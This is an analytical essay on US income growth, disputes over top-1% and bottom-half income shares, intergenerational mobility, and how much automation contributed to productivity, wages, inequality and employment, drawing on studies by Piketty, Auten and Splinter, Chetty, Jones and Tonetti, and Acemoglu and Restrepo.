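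Counting transfers and taxes changes measured income growth most for the poorest households. Watson and Kraschel, of the Tax Foundation, report from the CBO's data that income after transfers and taxes has doubled since 1979 for the lowest fifth and risen by 65% for the middle three-fifths. It grew even more for the highest fifth, and more than sevenfold for the top 0.01% of households. The top 1% received 7% of all such income in 1979 and 14% in 2022. Most of that increase came from the middle three-fifths, whose share fell by 6 percentage points.

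The poorest fifth may feel less of an improvement than the growth in their income suggests, because much of it came as health insurance. Medicaid and the related programme for children were worth 9% of the group's income before transfers in 1979 and 48% in 2022, or about $12,600 per household. The insurance is very valuable to a family that needs an operation, but the CBO counts it at what it costs the government, and the family can't use it to pay the rent. Tax credits, which are paid in money, grew from 1% of the group's income to 12%.

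These figures describe groups whose members change. Larrimore and Splinter found that a third of the people in the top 1% leave it within a year and two-thirds within a decade. Counting income over two decades instead of one year lowers the top 1%'s recent share of reported income by more than a tenth. Measured this way, inequality is somewhat lower than in single-year data, but it has still risen.

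The sources disagree about who gained in 2025, the most recent year. Contreras reports that, in Census Bureau data, income rose by 1.7% for the highest-earning tenth of Americans and did not change significantly for the lowest tenth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated real growth of 1.5% for the lowest fifth, 2.7% for the middle three fifths and 2.0% for the highest, according to Equitable Growth (2026), a research group that focuses on inequality. In both sets of figures the lowest-income group gained least, but one year is too little data to conclude much more.

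### The dispute over the top 1% and the bottom half

Economists have argued for years about how much American inequality has risen. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose work made the income share of the top 1% famous, disagree with Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who wrote their study while working for the Treasury and Congress's tax committee. Both teams start from tax returns and try to distribute all of national income, which is GDP minus depreciation plus net income from abroad.

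The two teams agree about the income that people report to the tax authorities. The top 1%'s share of that income, leaving out capital gains, rose from 8.0% in 1979 to 17.6% in 2019. But only about 60% of national income appears on individual tax returns. The rest includes profits that companies keep, health insurance that employers pay for, earnings inside pension funds and income that people hide. Nobody has complete records of who receives the rest, so both teams have to assume how it is distributed.

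The table draws on two works with the main title *Income Inequality in the United States*, one by Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) and one by Auten and Splinter (2024).

| Result | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% share before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Change in that share since 1979 | +8.2 points | +4.4 points |
| Change in the top 1% share after tax since 1979 | +6.6 points | +1.4 points |
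| Real income of the bottom half before tax, 1979–2019 | almost unchanged | up by more than a third |

Auten and Splinter find that the bottom half's real income after taxes and transfers rose by two-thirds. The after-tax results are just as far apart over a longer period. *Measuring Income Inequality*, by Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe, compares two series in which the top 1%'s after-tax share rose between 1960 and 2019, from 9% to 15% in one and from 8% to 9% in the other.

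The top 1%'s estimated share of national income depends heavily on who receives the income missing from tax returns. Reported income was 58% of national income in 2019, and by Piketty and colleagues' count the top 1% received 17.2% of it, or about 10% of national income. By a rough calculation, they must also have received about a fifth of the missing income for their total share to be 19.0%, but only about a tenth for it to be 13.8%.

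Piketty and colleagues trace three-quarters of the disagreement to eight kinds of income. The five below matter most to the disagreement or are the most debated. The last affects only after-tax income.

| Income in 2019 | Share of national income | Part going to the top 1%, Piketty and colleagues | Part going to the top 1%, Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' untaxed profits | 2.2% | 65% | 11% |
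| Untaxed profits of S-corporations | 1.7% | 56% | 28% |
| Unreported income | 4.6% | 28% | 11% |
| Earnings in retirement accounts | 6.7% | 10% | 6% |
| Government consumption | 15.7% | 15% | 6% |

**Untaxed business profits.** Partnerships and S-corporations are private firms whose profits go on their owners' personal tax returns. Suppose a partnership earns $10 million and spends it on a drilling rig that will last 20 years. The tax code may let it deduct the full price at once, so it reports no profit. The national accounts deduct only the first year's wear of $500,000, so they count $9.5 million of income that doesn't appear on any tax return.

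Piketty and colleagues assign this income to the owners of partnerships. Auten and Splinter distribute it according to the depreciation that people claim on their own returns, but only 5% of that depreciation comes from partnerships, and most comes from sole proprietors such as ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. Piketty and colleagues seem to have the better argument, because the income arises almost entirely in partnerships. When they tried other assumptions about who owns the partnerships, the top 1% still received between 55% and 72% of the income. Together with S-corporations, this accounts for 41% of the disagreement over the rise in the pre-tax share since 1979.

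**Unreported income.** Auten and Splinter rely on random tax audits, which find a good deal of evasion by people who report business losses and modest incomes. Critics object that auditors examine sole proprietors thoroughly but rarely look inside partnerships, where rich people's evasion would be. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* treats unreported income as the largest difference between the two studies. Piketty and colleagues now call this a misunderstanding, because Auten and Splinter's comparison combined evasion and legally untaxed profits on one line. Evasion alone explains only 5% of the disagreement about the trend, since it affects the top 1%'s share by similar amounts in 1979 and 2019.

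**Retirement income.** Auten and Splinter assign part of pension funds' investment earnings to people whose pensions have no fund behind them, mainly government workers. That is hard to justify, because a pension with no assets has no investment earnings. But they were right that Piketty, Saez and Zucman originally counted money that savers moved between retirement accounts as income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman have since corrected their estimates of retirement income.

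**Government spending.** Auten and Splinter divide half of the spending on defence, police, schools and roads equally among all residents, at about $4,500 each in 2019. This lowers the top 1%'s after-tax share by 1.4 points. The other team scales everybody's income up in proportion, so this spending doesn't affect the comparison. Neither choice is wrong, but the second seems better for judging what households can afford, because people can't buy groceries with their share of defence spending.

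Auten and Splinter's best points are about the tax returns themselves. About a third of the rise in the top 1%'s reported share between 1962 and 2019 came in the years around the tax reform of 1986. The reform cut the top personal rate from 50% to 28%, below the corporate rate, so owners had a reason to turn their companies into firms whose profits go on personal returns. Some of the apparent jump in top incomes was existing income that had moved onto personal returns. Marriage also fell much more among people with low and middle incomes than at the top. This increased the total number of tax returns, so the top 1% of returns included more rich households.

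In a December 2023 reply, quoted in the blog post *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Auten and Splinter said that other assumptions would change their top 1% shares little. In 2025 they argued that their method fits the actual distribution of partnership depreciation better, and extended their series to 2022. The extended series shows the top 1%'s share up another percentage point since 2019, both before and after tax. In their latest comment, from August 2026, Piketty and colleagues recalculated Auten and Splinter's results with all eight items changed. This increased the rise in the top 1%'s after-tax share since 1979 from 1.4 percentage points to 5.3.

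Outside economists have been reluctant to say which study is right. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, don't choose between them, and argue that any comprehensive measure of income requires controversial choices. Kopczuk told The Economist (*Why economists are at war over inequality*) that the studies together provide "(wide) bounds for where the truth might be". The CBO's pre-tax series, which uses a different definition of income, falls between the studies' estimates. It shows the top 1%'s share rising from 9% in 1979 to 16% in 2019.

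The bottom half matters more than the top 1% to the argument from rising incomes, and the disagreement about its income growth is at least as serious. Some estimates show no growth over forty years, while others show modest growth. Sacerdote's evidence on plumbing, cars and floor space makes complete stagnation hard to believe. But even Auten and Splinter's after-tax figure for the bottom half is well below the growth in GDP per person, which was about 90% between 1979 and 2019.

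### Sharing growth before and after the 1970s

The gains were once shared more equally. *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998* (Piketty and Saez, 2003) uses tax returns to trace top incomes back to the start of the federal income tax. The highest-income tenth of Americans received around 45% of reported income in the late 1920s and the 1930s. Their share fell to about a third during the Second World War, stayed there until the 1970s and then rose again.

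Shifts of this size matter as much as the growth rate. If average income grows by 1.8% a year, it doubles in forty years. If the top tenth's share of income falls from 45% to 33% in that time, the average income of everyone else rises by about 150%. If the share instead rises from 33% to 45%, their average income rises by only about 67%.

The amounts are also uncertain for the early decades. Auten and Splinter cite research by Vincent Geloso and co-authors finding that estimates of top incomes before the Second World War are too high because they don't properly account for changes in tax policy. If so, inequality fell by less in the 1940s than Piketty and Saez thought, though few economists doubt that it fell.

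### Children who earn more than their parents

*The Fading American Dream* (Raj Chetty and co-authors, 2017) compared the household incomes of Americans at about age 30 with those of their parents at a similar age, after adjusting for inflation. About 92% of children born in 1940 had higher incomes than their parents, compared with only about 50% of those born in 1980.

They then estimated how much of the decline came from slower growth and how much from less equal sharing of it. If the economy had grown as fast for the 1980 group as it did for the 1940 group, but with the gains divided as they actually were, 62% would have out-earned their parents. If growth had stayed at its actual, slower rate but had been shared as broadly as it was for the 1940 group, 80% would have. Unequal sharing therefore explains most of the decline. They calculated that the economy would have to grow by more than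 6% a year for growth alone to restore the share of people out-earning their parents to the 1940 group's level.

In *The American Dream Is Not Dead* (2020), Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that the 50% figure is too gloomy. He compared people in their forties with their parents at similar ages and found that 73% had higher real household incomes, including 86% of those who grew up in the poorest fifth. Age probably explains some of the difference between the 50% and 73% estimates, since people now study longer and marry later, so many have not reached their normal household income at 30. Chetty and co-authors' headline figures also use the retrospective CPI and do not adjust for smaller families, and both choices lower the share of children in recent generations who have higher incomes than their parents did.

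The figure for 1940 is also high partly because the parents of children born that year had their incomes measured before the country had fully recovered from the Depression, which made those incomes easier to exceed. Strain's objections are good reasons to think that most Americans still out-earn their parents. They are much weaker reasons to doubt the decline, because the 73% comes from a different method and can't be compared with the 92%.

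## How much of the rise is due to automation

Real GDP per person in the United States rose about sevenfold between 1929 and 2025, while machines spread through farms, factories and offices. These trends alone do not show that automation raised incomes, because two series that both rise for decades will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Almost anything else that grew over the century would match the rise in income equally well, including years of schooling, life expectancy and the number of women in paid work.

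High incomes can also lead to automation, since firms have more reason to automate where workers are scarce and expensive. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites research showing that the countries with the most old people relative to workers also have the most robots per worker. A chart of robots against incomes in those countries can't show whether robots raised incomes or firms bought robots because young workers were scarce.

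Comparing when technologies spread with when productivity grew doesn't help much either. Computers spread through American offices in the 1970s and 1980s, when productivity growth was slow. The benefits may have come late, as they had with electric motors, but a theory that allows for delays of unknown length can fit nearly any pattern of growth. To estimate automation's contribution, researchers need some idea of how incomes would have grown without it.

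### Growth accounting

Economists usually start with growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow set out in 1957. It divides the growth of output between the inputs that firms use and a remainder:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

Capital's and labour's shares of income are the weights because, in a competitive market, a firm pays for each input roughly what it adds to output. With capital's share at 35%, the average for American private business since 1950, 10% more capital (machinery, buildings and software) raises output by about 3.5%. Subtracting the growth of hours worked from both sides gives the growth of output per hour, and the first term then uses the growth of capital per hour worked. Statisticians also adjust labour for education and experience, so an hour from an experienced engineer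 counts for more than an hour from a school-leaver.

Total factor productivity growth is calculated as the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. The FRED Blog's *Artificial intelligence and aggregate productivity* uses data centres to show how total factor productivity differs from labour productivity. A new data centre adds capital, so it can raise output per hour, but its effect on total factor productivity depends on whether output rises by more than the capital stock.

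Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use official data for American private business, in which total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the growth of output per hour in nonfarm business since 1947 at 2.1% a year. The two series cover slightly different sectors and years, but together they give a reasonable long-run split:

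| Source of growth | % a year | Effect over 73 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 1.2 | 2.4-fold |
| More capital per hour, and more educated and experienced workers | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |
| Output per hour | 2.1 | 4.6-fold |

The remainder was even larger in an earlier period. Solow found that American output per hour doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed seven-eighths of the increase to "technical change", his name for the remainder.

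Total factor productivity reflects more than technology, and technology includes more than automation. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a measure of our ignorance, because it rises for any reason that lets the same inputs produce more. It rises when a shop organises its deliveries better, when a vaccine keeps workers healthy, or when customers value a new product more than the old one. The official figures exclude the effect of more years of schooling, but they include the effects of better teaching and of any bias in the price index.

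Some of the largest gains in average income may have come from removing barriers that kept women and black Americans out of many jobs. In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010 the share had fallen to 62%. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow, 2019) estimates that better use of the talents of women and black Americans explains 20% to 40% of the growth in market output per person over that period. The estimate depends heavily on the paper's model, but even if the true share is much smaller, that part of the growth had little to do with automation.

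The remainder also excludes some of automation's effect. A welding robot is capital, so growth accounting records part of its effect in the second row of the table. Automation's contribution could therefore be higher or lower than the 1.2%.

### Robots and electric motors

One way to estimate automation's effect is to study a single kind of machine. Graetz and Michaels (2018) did this in *Robots at work* for industrial robots in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They combined the robot industry's delivery records with data on output and hours in 14 industries, and tested whether output per hour grew faster where firms added more robots.

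Firms might have bought robots because they were already doing well, so Graetz and Michaels looked at which industries were suited to robots before the robots arrived. They used American data from 1980 on the share of hours in occupations that robots could later replace and the share of tasks that involved reaching and handling. The published version of *Robots at Work* attributes about 0.36 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth to robots, which adds up to about 5% over the 14 years studied. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

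Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, repeated the analysis with the original code, supplied by Graetz and Michaels. They found that the result came mostly from comparing manufacturing with industries that hardly use robots, such as farming, construction and education. Manufacturing industries added an average of 1.97 robots per million hours worked, while the others added 0.08. Anything else that made productivity grow faster in manufacturing than in those industries would therefore look like an effect of robots.

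Graetz and Michaels made this worse by using each industry's rank in robot growth instead of the number of robots it added. The median industry added 0.087 more robots per million hours than the industry at the 5th percentile, and the industry at the 95th percentile added 7.8 more than the median. They treated these two gaps as equal, although the second was about 90 times as large.

Among manufacturers alone, Bekhtiar and colleagues' simplest estimate of the productivity effect was close to zero. When they allowed for differences in the age and sex of the workforce, the effect was significant again, but the effect on wages turned negative. They found no effect for 2008 to 2015. The reaching-and-handling measure also failed within manufacturing, because industries with more of that work had added fewer robots.

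A later version of *Robots at Work?*, published by Bekhtiar and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024, is less severe. It compares only manufacturing and mining industries, and finds that this restriction halves the productivity effect and makes the price effect insignificant. Half of 0.36 points a year would still be a respectable contribution from one type of machine. But most automation involves other machines. A count of industrial robots leaves out tractors, cash machines and all software on ordinary computers, so even an exact estimate of the robots' effect wouldn't cover all automation.

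Electric motors had a much larger effect. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. Paul David compared industries in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Manufacturing's total factor productivity grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and he found that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of that acceleration.

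Motor capacity does not measure automation, though. Much of the gain came from redesigning factories around the motors, and a machinist whose lathe got its own motor still had to run it. Motors also drove hoists and conveyors, which replaced men who carried things. David's estimate combines both kinds of gain.

The evidence on workers has the same limitation. Quartz describes a study of early twentieth-century Sweden, published through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, which found that electrification created jobs for people with only a primary education, reduced inequality and did not cause mass layoffs. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about automation than about electrification, because electricity may have helped workers precisely where it did not replace them.

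### An estimate for the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate the contribution of all automation at once. They treat production as a fixed list of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. Every task is necessary, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. A restaurant that could cook instantly would still have to wait for somebody to carry out the plates. In this model:

growth of total factor productivity = growth from people and other sources + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

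For private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti find that the first term was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Since 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.3, the two terms add up to the recorded 1.2%. The figure for people is low, but it measures only how much better they got at a given task without a machine, after allowing for education. As an example, Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing how well a college graduate today and one in 1950 could invert a matrix by hand.

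How much of the rise is due to automation depends heavily on how automation is defined. In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself saves nothing, so under the narrowest definition, which counts only the switch, automation contributed zero. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have.

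Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have occurred. Improvements in machines would have added less and less to output, because the tasks left to people would have limited it. For farming, the loss would have been at least 28%. If machines had instead stopped taking over new tasks in 1987, the losses would have been at least 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for retail and software, and 20% for computers.

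These are useful calculations, but the headline number is fragile. A February 2026 summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gave the answer as "around half". The March version says 87%, and Jones and Tonetti call it preliminary. Within that version, the figure ranges from 57% to 134% depending on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. (A figure above 100% means that total factor productivity would have fallen without new automation.)

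The weakest part of the estimate is the count of tasks. No official series records which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate how automated they were in each decade. It put the automated share of tasks in private business at about a third in 1950. If the true rate of automation since then was half ChatGPT's estimate, people and other sources could account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth. Their data would then no longer support the conclusion that automation produced most of the growth.

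The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same speed. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted if machines could not take on new tasks. For instance, engineers might have designed better tools for human workers. The 87% is the share of past growth that came through newly automated tasks. Growth would have fallen by less than that if people had been free to look for alternatives.

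### How a machine changes the demand for workers

Even if automation caused most of the growth in output, workers may not have received the gains. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses a model of tasks to work out when workers receive them. Suppose, for example, that a parcel company employs people to unload, sort, pack and deliver, and then buys a machine that sorts.

The first effect is displacement. The company no longer needs sorters, and a smaller share of its revenue goes to workers. If nothing else changed, demand for labour would fall.

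But sorting is now cheaper. Through the mechanism that Burke and Sherk describe, lower prices bring in more parcels, so the company needs more packers and drivers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Its size depends on how much money the machine saves.

Capital accumulation comes more slowly. The machine has made investment more profitable, so firms build more sorters, vans and warehouses. The extra vans make drivers more productive, and demand for drivers rises further.

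Finally, reinstatement is the creation of new tasks that require people. Somebody has to maintain the sorters, and cheap delivery may lead to new activities, such as handling returns for online shops. Like the productivity effect, these new tasks raise demand for labour, but they also raise labour's share of income, which displacement lowers and the productivity effect does not restore.

The later effects may not outweigh the first. Suppose that handling a load costs $100, all of it wages, and that sorting accounts for $10. If a machine sorts for $9.50, the price falls to $99.50 and customers might send 0.5% more parcels. The company needs 10% less labour for each load, so its wage bill falls by about 9.5%. If the machine sorts for $1, the price falls to $91, and an 11% rise in business would restore the original wage bill. The better machine is therefore less of a threat to workers, contrary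 to what many people expect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technologies for machines that replace workers but raise productivity only slightly. Quartz gives the example of self-checkout, which lets shops employ fewer cashiers but leaves customers to do much of the work and hardly makes groceries cheaper. Cash machines saved much more. Quartz reports that they cut the number of tellers at an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. By these figures, urban branches had 18.6 tellers in 2004 for every 20 in 1988, so the productivity effect was strong but did not quite offset displacement within the banks.

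For the economy as a whole, a simple relation links all this to pay:

growth of pay per worker ≈ growth of output per worker + growth of the labour share

Pay per worker equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. This follows from the definition of the labour share, so it holds whatever causes either to change. Suppose automation raises output per worker by 10% while the labour share falls from 60% to 54%. Pay per worker then falls by 1%, because 1.10 × 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.99. Adding the growth rates of 10% and −10% gives zero instead, because the sum is only approximate when changes are this large. Output per worker would have to rise by about 11% to keep pay level.

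### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how the balance between displacement and reinstatement has changed in the United States. They took the change in each industry's labour share, removed the part they could explain by changes in wages and the cost of capital, and treated the rest as a change in the tasks that people do. They counted a fall in an industry's adjusted labour share over a five-year period as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

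| Effect on demand for labour, % a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first forty years, new tasks almost exactly made up for those lost to automation, and demand for labour grew about as fast as productivity. In the next thirty, automation took over tasks faster and new ones appeared more slowly. The gap between these two effects was 0.35% a year, which by the end of the period left demand for labour about 10% lower than productivity growth alone would have made it.

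This is the best evidence that the era of widely shared growth depended on new tasks, not on automation alone. But the table also shows that the productivity effect fell by nearly 0.9 points between the two periods, while the net effect of displacement and reinstatement worsened by only about 0.3. Slow productivity growth therefore held back demand for labour more than the change in tasks did. If the newer machines had raised productivity as much as the older ones, workers might have coped with faster displacement.

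Automation also contributed to the productivity row, along with everything else that raised output, so the 10% is not automation's net effect. We can't tell from the table how much of the 1.54% came from the machines that displaced workers.

The method also doesn't measure automation directly. If an industry's labour share falls because its firms have gained market power or sent their most labour-intensive work abroad, the fall counts as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their interpretation against other data and found that tasks shifted away from labour most in industries with more robots and more routine work, and towards labour in industries with more new job titles. Automation is therefore a likely cause of much of the pattern, though not of every change in the labour share. The method can also understate both displacement and reinstatement. When a car maker installs robots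 and hires software engineers in the same five years, the estimates include only the difference between the two effects, so the true figures were probably both larger.

### Automation and wage inequality

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo set out to explain which workers lost out from automation. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country, then estimated how many of each group's tasks machines had taken over since 1980. A group scored high if it had done a lot of routine work in industries where the labour share later fell. They also made a second estimate using only the part of that fall associated with robots, specialised machinery and software.

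The groups that lost more tasks had much slower wage growth. Differences in task loss account for 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016, and controlling for market power and the decline of unions did not weaken the relationship. In a fuller model that lets displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs, automation reduced the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8% and of women without one by 2.3%.

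That is a large share for one cause, and it is hard to reconcile with Mishel and Bivens' estimate that policy explains most of the gap between productivity and median pay. The two can overlap, because the estimate for policy may include some effects of automation. The figures also measure different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 50% to 70% covers only differences between groups, so it leaves out the growth of inequality among people of the same age, sex and education. It also leaves out any benefit that automation brought equally to all 500 groups.

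The estimate of automation's effect on average incomes comes from a model, which implies modest gains. If machines take over tasks that account for 10% of all costs and do them 30% more cheaply, the economy saves 3%, but the people who used to do those tasks can lose far more than 3% of their pay. Automation may therefore have been a major cause of American wage inequality since 1980 but a minor cause of the rise in average income over the same years.

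Jones and Tonetti's result is hard to reconcile with this, partly because the two studies count different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the saving when a machine replaces a worker, while Jones and Tonetti credit automation with all the later improvement in that machine. If a spreadsheet took over a clerk's sums in 1985, Acemoglu and Restrepo count the saving once, while Jones and Tonetti add the gains from every faster computer since. Neither method is wrong, so people can cite Jones and Tonetti to argue that automation made people rich, or Acemoglu and Restrepo to argue that it made them unequal for little benefit.

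### When pay rises as the labour share falls

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share has usually been good for workers, unlike in the parcel example and in the table since 1987. Workers would get all of a small output if machines did nothing and none of a large output if machines did everything, so pay is highest at some labour share in between. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, this best share depends only on capital per hour of work.

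They then estimate where 12 rich countries stand and conclude that the labour share is too high in all of them. For the United States, they find that reducing the share by 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%, raises average pay by 2.4%, implying that output per hour rises by about 3.4%. On this basis they attribute 15.7% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. In the other 11 countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they think held wage growth back by about 6%.

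A fall in the labour share is not always a loss to workers. If output per worker in the earlier example had risen by 20% instead of 10%, pay would have risen by 8% despite the same fall in the share. In Yango's model, better AI similarly raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest, but those estimates are based largely on older machines.

The 15.7% figure depends heavily on the assumption of competition. Suppose firms with few rivals raise their prices from 10% above cost to 20% above cost. The labour share and real pay both fall by about 8%, while output per hour does not rise. Autor and Kausik say that a fall in the labour share caused by market power would lower wages directly. Economists disagree about how much of the American decline since 2000 came from market power, but any part that did has to be taken out of the 15.7%.

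Constant returns means that doubling all inputs doubles output. This describes a bakery fairly well but software poorly, because software is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy. To recover the cost of writing a program, a software firm has to charge more than the cost of one more copy. The assumptions of constant returns and of prices equal to the cost of one more unit therefore tend to fail together in the industries that supply much of today's automation.

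A more basic problem is that the estimate depends on the units used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik change the labour share while holding total factor productivity fixed. In the simplest version of their equation, which is close to the one they estimate for the United States, output per hour is proportional to capital per hour raised to the power of one minus the labour share. If capital is $200 per hour of work and the labour share falls from 60% to 59%, output per hour is multiplied by 200^0.01, a rise of 5.4%, and pay rises by 3.7%. If the same capital is recorded in thousands of dollars, as 0.2, output per hour is multiplied by 0.2^0.01, a fall of 1.6%, and pay falls by 3.2%.

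The economy is the same in both calculations. Autor and Kausik converted yen, pounds and kronor into euros to make the countries comparable, but the choice of one euro or one dollar as the unit is still arbitrary. This objection invalidates their claim that all 12 countries are above the best labour share, as well as the 15.7% figure. It doesn't affect their theorem, which is only that a best labour share exists under certain conditions.

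## What total employment shows about lost jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that machines took over tasks faster after 1987 than before, and that new tasks appeared more slowly. If that had led to technological unemployment, the US unemployment rate should have drifted upwards, but it has not.

The table compares years when the economy was doing well, because recessions raise unemployment with or without new machines. The 1929 figure comes from an official table, *Civilian population and labor force, 1929–2014* (2015). The other annual figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1933 to date*, and the newest are from the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

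| Year | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2% | no figure |
| 1953 | 2.9% | 57.1% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 58.0% |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 59.9% |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 64.4% |
| 2019 | 3.7% | 60.8% |
| October 2026 | 4.1% | 59.3% |

Unemployment was far higher in bad years, reaching 24.9% in 1933 and nearly 10% in 1982 and 2010. It fell again each time, though after 1933 that took until World War II. *Is this time different?* (Belbase and Zulkarnain, 2019) charts the rate back to 1900 and also finds no lasting rise.

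The unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work, so it can fall when people stop looking. In November 2026 it dropped to 4.0% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force had shrunk by 178,000 people in a month. In October, 6.0 million people wanted a job but weren't looking. Counting them as unemployed would have raised that month's rate from 4.1% to 7.4%.

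The share of adults with a job avoids this problem, but it depends on who the adults are. It rose until 2000 mainly because women took paid jobs, and it has fallen since partly because more of the population has retired.

### Shorter weeks and fewer men in work

The usual week in an American factory fell from close to 60 hours around 1900 to about 40 by 1950. Average weekly hours for production and nonsupervisory workers in private firms fell from 38.5 in 1964 to 33.8 in October 2026, partly because more people now work part time.

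The employment rate can hold steady even when the amount of work each person does falls a lot, because shorter hours spread the work over more people. About 164 million Americans have a job, and the average week in private firms is 34.4 hours. If everyone worked 50 hours, the same total hours would employ only about 113 million people. Longer weeks would not put the other 50 million out of work, since people working them would also produce, earn and spend more.

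Only about 3% of employed people were working part time in October because they couldn't get full-time hours, so short weeks seem to suit most of the people who work them today. The long fall in hours therefore looks more like a benefit of higher productivity than like hidden unemployment.

The decline in work among men aged 25 to 54 is more worrying, because most of them have finished their education and few have retired. About 94% of them had a job in the mid-1960s, compared with about 86% in recent years. The official figures leave out prisoners, so the true decline is somewhat larger. At today's population, the eight-point drop equals roughly five million men. Most of them are not looking for work, so the decline hardly affects the unemployment rate. It is also hard to see in the share of all adults with a job, because the share of women with a job rose from about a third in the early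 1950s to 57% in 2000.

Automation is one plausible cause. Deming, Ong and Summers note in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) that the automation of blue-collar production jobs hit less educated men hardest. But imports closed many of the same factories, and poor health and disability benefits also kept men out of work, so automation can't account for the whole decline.

### What people predicted in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2013

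In 1930 Keynes called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment", though people often cite him as having wrongly predicted mass unemployment. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, and people to work about 15 hours a week. American real GDP per person has risen about sevenfold since 1929, which is within his range, but the average work week is still more than twice as long as he predicted.

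Machines were not the main cause of unemployment in the 1930s either. The number of unemployed Americans rose from 1.55 million in 1929 to 4.34 million in 1930, and machines do not spread that fast. Output per person also fell steeply, whereas it should hold steady or rise when machines replace workers. In 1944, when the government was buying weapons on a huge scale, unemployment was 1.2%, even though factories had better machines than in 1929.

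In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation. The commission argued in its 1966 report that technology eliminates jobs but not work, and it blamed the unemployment of the time mainly on weak demand. Deming, Ong and Summers make the commission sound more alarmed. They report that it recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through a coming wave of automation, and that the wave never came. Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the share of adults with a job is now higher than it was in 1964.

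In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within "a decade or two". Deming notes in *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, that the country had 22 million more jobs eleven years later. This is weak evidence against the estimate, because half of all jobs could disappear while even more new ones appeared. Changes in the mix of occupations are a better test of the estimate.

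### How fast occupations have changed since 1880

Deming and colleagues measured that mix with census records from 1880 to 2000 and a large annual survey after that. They sorted workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad groups of occupations and calculated what they call churn:

churn = sum over all groups of |share of jobs at the end of the decade − share at the start|

Between 2012 and 2022, sales occupations fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of jobs, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%. These changes add 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn, which counts both gains and losses. Because one group's gain is another's loss, churn of 10 points means that 5% of jobs moved between groups.

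The biggest change was the move out of farming. More than 40% of workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1880, but only about 3% were by 1970. The share fell by nearly 8 points between 1880 and 1900. The most volatile period was 1940 to 1970, when farming lost another 13 points and transport fell from 15% to 8% of jobs as cars and lorries replaced railways. Construction, repair, office and professional work grew quickly over the same period.

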